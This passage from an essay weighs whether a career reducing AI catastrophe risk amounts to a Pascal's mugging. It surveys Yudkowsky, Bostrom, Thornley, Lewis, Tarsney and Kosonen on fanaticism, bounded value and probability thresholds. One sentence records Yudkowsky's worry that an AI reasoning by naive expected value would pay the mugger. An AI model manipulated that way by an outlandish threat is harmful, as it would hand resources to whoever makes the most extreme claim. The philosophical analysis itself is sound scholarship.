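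His third complaint is that using the gambit repeatedly greatly shrinks the estimate. The career that lowers the risk by one in ten million saves a billion lives in expectation if 10¹⁶ people are at stake. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the time of perils, a 1% chance to a population that large if the danger does pass, and a 1% chance to the moral view that future people count fully. The billion falls to 10 million, then 100,000, then 1,000. The career also saves 800 lives among people already alive, so including the distant future only slightly more than doubles the estimate.

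Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him. He had criticised the habit of picking the most likely picture of the future and then calculating as if it were certain, and hadn't set out to show that the time of perils has a 1% chance. This criticism seems right, because an improbable outcome can still contribute most of the expected value. Chappell also denied that sceptics get to treat their own starting beliefs as the default and demand evidence from everyone else. People disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and he finds it just as strange to be almost certain that humanity won't become safe.

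Several readers thought the carols were a poor comparison. Nearly everyone wants to avoid dying in a disaster, whereas nobody wants an eternity of carols, and people will probably keep trying to prevent disasters as long as they exist. That is some reason to expect the risk to fall, though not to expect it to reach one in a million per century. Thorstad doesn't publish a probability for the time of perils because he doesn't think he has given adequate grounds for one. A very low figure would need grounds too, and it is hard to justify either 1% or one in a quadrillion by not knowing the probability.

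Another commenter on the exchange accepted that the future might well be astronomically good but doubted that anyone could make that more likely. The value of preventing extinction this year depends on how long humanity then survives. Delaying extinction by a second is worth very little, adding about 317 years of life across 10 billion people, while a further billion years of survival would be worth an enormous amount. To argue from the possibility of such a future that a career is valuable, one needs a reason to think the work makes long-lasting survival more likely.

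The objection about inventing possibilities is most damaging here. Someone can easily claim that there must be at least a one in ten million chance that a particular researcher's work at an AI company prevents a catastrophe, and can just as easily claim the same chance that it causes one. People who know the companies well take the second possibility seriously. A researcher who wants to count only the first needs evidence about what the particular job does, such as whether the team's findings have ever delayed a release.

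## Pascal's mugging and the size of one person's chance

Even a researcher who is sure that their work helps may wonder whether a one-in-ten-million chance of averting a catastrophe is too small to base a career on. Critics sometimes compare such a career to paying Pascal's mugger, an imaginary stranger who promises something so enormous that even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify giving him money. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. The mugger promises only finite amounts, which, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, separates the problem from the known paradoxes of infinity.

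### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky invented the case in 2007, in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The number in the threat, 3↑↑↑↑3, is vastly larger still.

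Such a number takes only a few characters to write. A common way to set initial probabilities gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and an extra arrow makes the threat barely more complicated, so the number of lives grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky wouldn't have paid, but he couldn't explain what was wrong with the argument, and he worried that an AI built to reason this way would pay.

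Some readers replied that the stranger might just as well kill people because you paid, so the two possibilities cancel out. Yudkowsky had already considered this objection, which works only if the possibilities cancel exactly. With stakes this large, even a tiny difference between them would determine whether you should pay.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the case into a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger first offers to bring back 2,000 times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses because he thinks the man is much less likely to repay a large sum than a small one. This resembles Karnofsky's reason for shrinking extreme claims, and it protects Pascal as long as the probability he assigns to repayment falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows.

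The mugger then claims magical powers that can deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and would keep any promise however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

1,000 quadrillion days ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 days

Pascal can't find a mistake and hands over the wallet.

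Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) gives a version closer to existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly disease, and that the brewery behind a certain ale also makes vaccines but can't pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. About 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, the same figure Bostrom used for existential risk. If the pint costs $5.50, spending that money on mosquito nets would save a thousandth of a life. The pint is therefore the better purchase if the story has more than a one in 10¹⁹ chance of being true, and hardly anyone could justify a probability lower than that.

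### God's coin

People who work on AI safety often answer the comparison to Pascal's mugging by pointing out that an AI catastrophe isn't improbable. In April 2026, Elliott Thornley used a story to show why this reply fails. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. His offer is still a Pascal's mugging because the chance that giving him your wallet would change the outcome is tiny.

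Nobody should find this argument convincing, because what matters is the chance that handing over the wallet makes the difference, and that chance is minute however likely hell is. Similarly, a 10% baseline risk doesn't show that a particular career isn't a Pascal's mugging, because the amount by which one person reduces the risk also has to be large enough.

One reader thought Thornley was attacking a position few people hold, since critics of AI safety donations already complain that a donor can't influence the outcome. Another said people usually mention the high baseline risk when discussing what governments should do. Thornley accepted that the reply works for governments, because they probably can reduce a high risk, but thought the assumption that one person can do so was far too doubtful to leave unstated.

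Thornley still believes that the individual's chance is high enough, because almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, because if all 300 million people in a country used such connections and together removed a 10% risk, each would have reduced the risk by an average of one in 3 billion. Someone who claims a larger effect needs a reason to think their efforts would count for more than most people's, such as years of work on the problem.

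### Risks of one in a million

Whether one in ten million is absurdly small depends partly on how people treat other risks of that size. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, proposes that a chance of one in a million or more should raise no worries about muggings, because people routinely act on such chances:

- A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and this causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and plan for it before each take-off.
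- Someone who crosses a road without looking has roughly an 8 in a million chance of injury.
- An asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity has somewhere between a one in a million and a one in ten million chance of hitting the Earth in a century. Astronomers look for them anyway.

The road example also shows that the size of a chance depends on how one divides it up. A person who never looked would have nearly a one in five chance of injury over a lifetime of about 25,000 crossings. Lewis therefore asks only that a chance reach one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

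One of Thornley's readers objected to comparisons like these because looking before crossing takes a second, while a career takes forty years. Some people spend their careers reducing very small risks, including the engineers who make aircraft safer, but their effects accumulate. To use invented numbers, if an engineer lowers the chance of a crash by one in ten million per flight, and airlines operate 30 million flights a year, the engineer prevents about three crashes a year. An AI safety researcher gets only one attempt, and will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. This matters to someone averse to making no difference, but not to someone maximising expected value.

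Voting is a closer comparison, because a voter will almost certainly never decide a national election. Lewis estimates that the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. With 10 million voters, that is between one in ten million and one in a million, and the lower figure matches the career's chance in the first example. If the better party would make each of 20 million people $100 better off, a one-in-ten-million chance of electing it is worth $200 to them in total, which is a good return on an hour spent voting. The career takes about 80,000 hours and saves 800 lives in expectation, or one life for every 100 hours.

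The comparison has two weaknesses. People also vote to sustain democracy, or because the margin of victory affects what politicians do, so they may not be acting on a tiny chance of deciding the result. The voter's chance is also much better supported, since statisticians can check it against thousands of past elections. One of Lewis's readers argued that this is the real difference, because a chance is Pascalian when someone has more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Even a one in a trillion chance wouldn't be Pascalian if it came from good astronomical data.

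This standard is hard to meet in AI safety, where even one in 100,000 is a guess. Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters, but preferred to lower the estimate to account for it and then take the result at face value. That seems better than putting suspicious estimates in a separate category, because estimates can fall anywhere between measured and invented.

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a rule that rejects the usual projects for protecting the long-term future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo doesn't extend this defence to every probability, however small, and calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even at odds of one in a quadrillion.

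### Yudkowsky's two claims

Yudkowsky's view is stricter than Lewis's in one way and more generous in another. In 2013 he wrote that people who organise their lives around a one in 10,000 chance of some enormous reward will almost certainly fail. He was usually willing to ignore a one-off chance of 0.1%, and would have been uncomfortable building his life around even a 10% chance. Before checking Salamon's 2009 calculation, he promised to disown it if it gave safety work no more than a one in 2,000 chance of saving the world. The figure turned out to be 7%, which he compared to the odds people accept when they start internet companies.

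Yudkowsky also warned against inventing low probabilities as an excuse. When the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions, Fermi called them a "remote possibility", and explained that he meant 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky thought 10% was too low, since nothing in known physics counted against a chain reaction. He suspected that Fermi would have named a smaller number if he had foreseen Rabi's answer.

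Yet Yudkowsky didn't object to people whose own contribution was tiny. A reader asked whether very slightly raising MIRI's chance of success was a bad reason to give it $100. The reader gave the money after Yudkowsky replied that each additional dollar is bound to have a very small effect when a large effort either succeeds or fails. Yudkowsky added that it would be Pascal's wager only if the whole route to humanity's survival had a tiny probability.

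These claims seem to conflict. Under the logarithmic model with 1,100 people in the field, a newcomer averts 16 microdooms, which is a one in 62,500 chance of making the difference. That is smaller than the one in 10,000 chance that Yudkowsky rejects. But he later explained that his rule applies to whole projects, not to each person's share, which makes the claims consistent. The rule also gives the right answer about God's coin, because the whole plan of preventing the bad outcome through a stranger's magic is hopeless, even though that outcome has a 50% chance.

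His reason for the rule was that a plan almost certain to fail is foolish. By that reasoning, the newcomer's plan is foolish too, because their contribution will almost certainly change nothing. The rule also depends on how the project is defined. Someone with a hopeless theory can describe it as part of AI safety, which as a whole may have decent prospects.

Suppose one researcher works alone on an idea with a one in ten million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and another is one of a million people on a project with a 10% chance. If the million contribute equally, each researcher lowers the risk by one in ten million, so both have the same expected impact. But people can argue sensibly about whether the large project's chance is 10% or 1%, then divide by a million to get each person's share, while nobody can tell whether the lone idea's chance is one in ten million or one in ten billion.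 Both of Yudkowsky's claims can therefore be read as advice about which estimates to trust, but they don't settle what to do when the probabilities are known.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

When the probabilities are known, a donor has to decide how much certainty to give up for a larger benefit. Fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, one of its few defenders, illustrates it with a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing an enormous number of happy minds to exist in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research if the number of minds is large enough, even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

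Few people find it attractive to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, but there is a strong step-by-step argument for doing so. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This looks like an excellent deal, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

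| Deals accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 deals the person dies shortly afterwards, as anyone could have predicted.

Someone who wants to avoid this ending has to refuse one of the deals. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a 0.1% cut in the probability. The only alternative is to accept that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the rule that an option better than a second one must also beat anything the second one beats.

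Timidity isn't absurd for years of life, since a person might get bored after a million years. It is harder to defend for saving lives. Someone who is timid about lives will, at some point, prefer a given chance of saving a certain number of people to a chance 99.9% as large of saving any larger number, even though the additional people would value their lives as much as the first ones do.

Wilkinson adds an argument about things nobody can change. Suppose the total value of the world depends partly on how good people's lives were in ancient India, which we don't know. Wilkinson shows that, given the right kind of uncertainty about this, the long shot offers a better chance of reaching any given level of total value. Even an opponent of fanaticism should then choose it. Yet the opponent also knows they would switch to the safe option if a historian revealed the truth about India, whatever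 it was. It seems irrational for a decision about malaria to depend on whether we know how good lives were in ancient India.

### The cost of refusing small shifts in probability

Someone who rejects fanaticism might adopt the opposite rule of always choosing a sure benefit over a small enough chance of a larger one. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that this rule leads to contradictions once it is broad enough to cover real decisions.

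People rarely choose between a sure thing and a long shot. Humanity has a substantial chance of survival regardless of what one researcher does, and the career in the first example raises that chance from 90% to 90.00001%. A voter likewise adds very slightly to a candidate's existing chance of winning. The rule applies to these choices only if it requires preferring a sure benefit to any small enough shift in probability, however much better one outcome is than the other.

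A simplified version of Tarsney's proof uses a die with a thousand sides and a person who ignores shifts of one in a thousand. The person starts with a plan that saves 1,001 people whatever the die shows. One deal would save an additional person in every case, but 1,001 fewer if the die lands on 1. The person accepts, since the benefit is sure and the loss has only a one in a thousand chance. The next deal has the same terms for a 2, and so on. After a thousand deals, every side of the die has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,001:

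1,001 + 1,000 − 1,001 = 1,000

The person has exchanged a plan that certainly saves 1,001 people for one that certainly saves 1,000, and considered every step an improvement. Someone maximising expected value would have refused every deal, because each one adds one life and loses 1.001 on average.

Someone who ignores only shifts below one in 10¹⁵ would have to accept a thousand trillion deals before ending up worse off, and no one will be offered that many. Tarsney admits that this makes the contradiction easier to tolerate, but still considers it a serious drawback. The proof also doesn't show that fanaticism is right. Tarsney favours a middle position, in which a person may regard neither a sure benefit nor a small shift in probability as better than the other, provided their choices are consistent over time. This person could accept the first 999 deals but would have to refuse the last.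 Under this position, someone may choose health donations over AI safety, or the reverse.

### Putting a limit on value

Economists and philosophers have also proposed stopping the mugger by limiting how good an outcome can be. If no outcome is worth more than saving 10 billion lives, Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion chance can't be worth more than a millionth of a life, or about half a cent at GiveWell's estimated cost of saving a life. Under the same limit, a career that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in ten million can't be worth more than 1,000 lives, however long the future might be.

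The drawback of this approach is that it can be too timid. Close to the limit, saving more lives adds almost no value, so the approach implies that it is better to save some very large number of people for certain than to take a 99.9% chance of saving any other number, however large.

A limit also doesn't reliably favour the sure benefit. Tarsney points out that if humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world will probably end up close to the limit anyway, and saving a few more lives will then hardly count. As an example, suppose the value of N future lives is:

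10 billion × N ÷ (N + 10 billion)

Suppose the value of a future in which N people live is close to N when N is small and never exceeds 10 billion. Suppose also that the baseline risk of extinction is 10% and that 10¹⁶ people will live if humanity survives. A career that lowers the risk by one in 10 million is then worth almost 1,000 lives. A donation that saves 145 people adds practically nothing in the 90% of cases where humanity survives, so it is worth at most 14.5 lives, even with full credit in the cases where humanity dies out. The career is therefore about 70 times as good as the donation. Without the limit it would be nearly 7 million times as good, so the limit removes almost all of the career's advantage but doesn't reverse the choice.

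### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest proposal, suggested by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in the early eighteenth century, is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The philosopher Petra Kosonen describes several versions and their thresholds in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignored. Condorcet preferred one in 144,768. A recent defender, Bradley Monton, sets his at about one in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a coin landing tails fifty times in a row, but thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

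The rule also has to specify which probabilities to compare with the threshold. A 10% risk of catastrophe spread evenly over a century gives each hour a risk of about one in 9 million. Under Condorcet's threshold, someone could ignore the risk in every hour and so ignore the catastrophe altogether. Another version avoids this by ranking all possible outcomes from worst to best and leaving out only the two extremes. Kosonen argues that extinction falls between those extremes because much worse and much better futures are both reasonably likely, so this version still counts a small reduction in the probability of extinction.

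The version of ignoring small probabilities that would exclude a safety career applies the threshold to the chance that the person's own work makes the difference. Catastrophe may happen whatever they do, it may not happen whatever they do, or their work may determine whether it happens. If the probability of the third possibility is below the threshold, they ignore it. Kosonen considers this the strongest use of thresholds against work on existential risk.

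Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, suggests ignoring outlandish possibilities rather than improbable ones. He contrasts the mugger with a warlord who, in exchange for pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but it fits what we know about weather, whereas the mugger's magic would overturn our understanding of the world. Kaczmarek would accept the warlord's offer and refuse the mugger's, even if both had the same expected value.

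This rule fits most people's reactions better than a threshold does. It also favours AI safety, since a research paper could help prevent a disaster without breaking any known law of nature. The rule only lets people ignore possibilities they hardly believe in, so finding superintelligent AI outlandish is not by itself a reason to dismiss it. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a catastrophe a 5% chance.

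### A million people with the same small chance

Thresholds have a more serious problem when many people use them. Suppose a million people each have a one in ten million chance of averting a catastrophe, and their chances add up. Together they would have a 10% chance of averting it, saving 800 million lives in expectation. But if each of them ignores chances below one in a million, none of them will try, and the 10% chance is lost.

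Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. Many defence systems could fire at it, each with a tiny chance of success, but enough of them together would probably stop it. If firing costs anything and every operator ignores tiny chances, none of them will fire.

The same reasoning applies to AI safety donations. Kosonen makes the very cautious assumptions that the risk from AI is 0.1% this century and that $1 billion would reduce that risk by a hundredth. A $10,000 donation then lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, which many people would ignore. Together, a hundred thousand such donations lower it by one in 100,000.

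Kosonen concludes that thresholds don't defeat the case for such work. If people should consider what they can achieve together, their combined chance is no longer negligible. Otherwise, the threshold rule sometimes leads everyone to disaster, which is a good reason to reject it. A commenter on *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* objected that someone who judges actions by their consequences can only choose their own action, so the group's chance shouldn't matter to them. Kosonen discusses two possible replies. People could follow whichever rule would have the best results if everyone followed it, or treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose.

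Calculating expected value avoids the problem without needing either reply. Each of the million people multiplies a one in ten million chance by 8 billion lives, gets an expected 800 lives saved, and tries to help unless they could do more good elsewhere. The commenter's objection makes the threshold harder to defend because it rules out the most obvious way to fix it.

The example works only because the chances add up. If a million people pay the same mugger, their money doesn't make him any more likely to be a wizard. Similarly, a million researchers might each have a one in ten million chance of success because they all rely on the same theory, which has a one in ten million chance of being true. Their joint chance would then be one in ten million instead of 10%.

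This gives a better reason for Yudkowsky's distinction. When a model starts from what the whole field could achieve and divides it among researchers, their individual chances add up to a substantial total if the starting figure is right. Someone who argues that their unusual idea must have at least a one in ten million chance of saving the world has no such total to support that figure.

### One in 100,000 and one in 100 million

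The earlier guesses at one person's effect ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. The next table applies each standard to both ends of that range.

| | One in 100,000 | One in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved among people now alive | 80,000 | 80 |
| Buffon's threshold, 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet's threshold, 1 in 144,768 | Count | Ignore |
| Lewis's safe level, 1 in a million | Count | Undecided |
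| Monton's threshold, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count |
| Joint effect of 1,100 such people | 1.1% | 1 in 91,000 |

A one in 100,000 chance is close to the risk of injury from crossing a road once without looking. Only Buffon's threshold would exclude it. The field as a whole would have a fair chance of success. The case for the career also doesn't depend on an astronomical number of future people, since saving 80,000 present lives in expectation is worth $440 million in GiveWell-equivalent dollars. A critic who accepts the one in 100,000 estimate can't reasonably call the career a Pascal's mugging. The better objection is that the estimate is too high, because it is a guess nobody has been able to test.

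If one person's chance of success is one in 100 million, the career is expected to save fewer people now alive than the 145 saved by donating $20,000 a year for forty years. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore donate, and doesn't need a theory of small probabilities to reach that conclusion.

The career can still save more lives than the donor if future people count. With Thorstad's constant 10% risk per century, it saves about 1,000 lives, which is seven times as many as the donor saves and not an astronomical number. With 10¹⁶ people, it saves 100 million, but the argument then resembles the one about the pint of ale, because almost any guess at the effect would be large enough to favor the career. The field's joint chance would also be only one in 91,000. Diminishing returns make the average researcher's effect about seven times that of one additional researcher.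 Allowing for this raises the joint chance to one in 13,000, which is still below the one in 10,000 that Yudkowsky considers too small for a whole project.

For such cases, Yudkowsky advised looking for something with a better chance of an equally large effect. For example, someone concerned about extinction could work on pandemics if they had a better chance of making a difference there.
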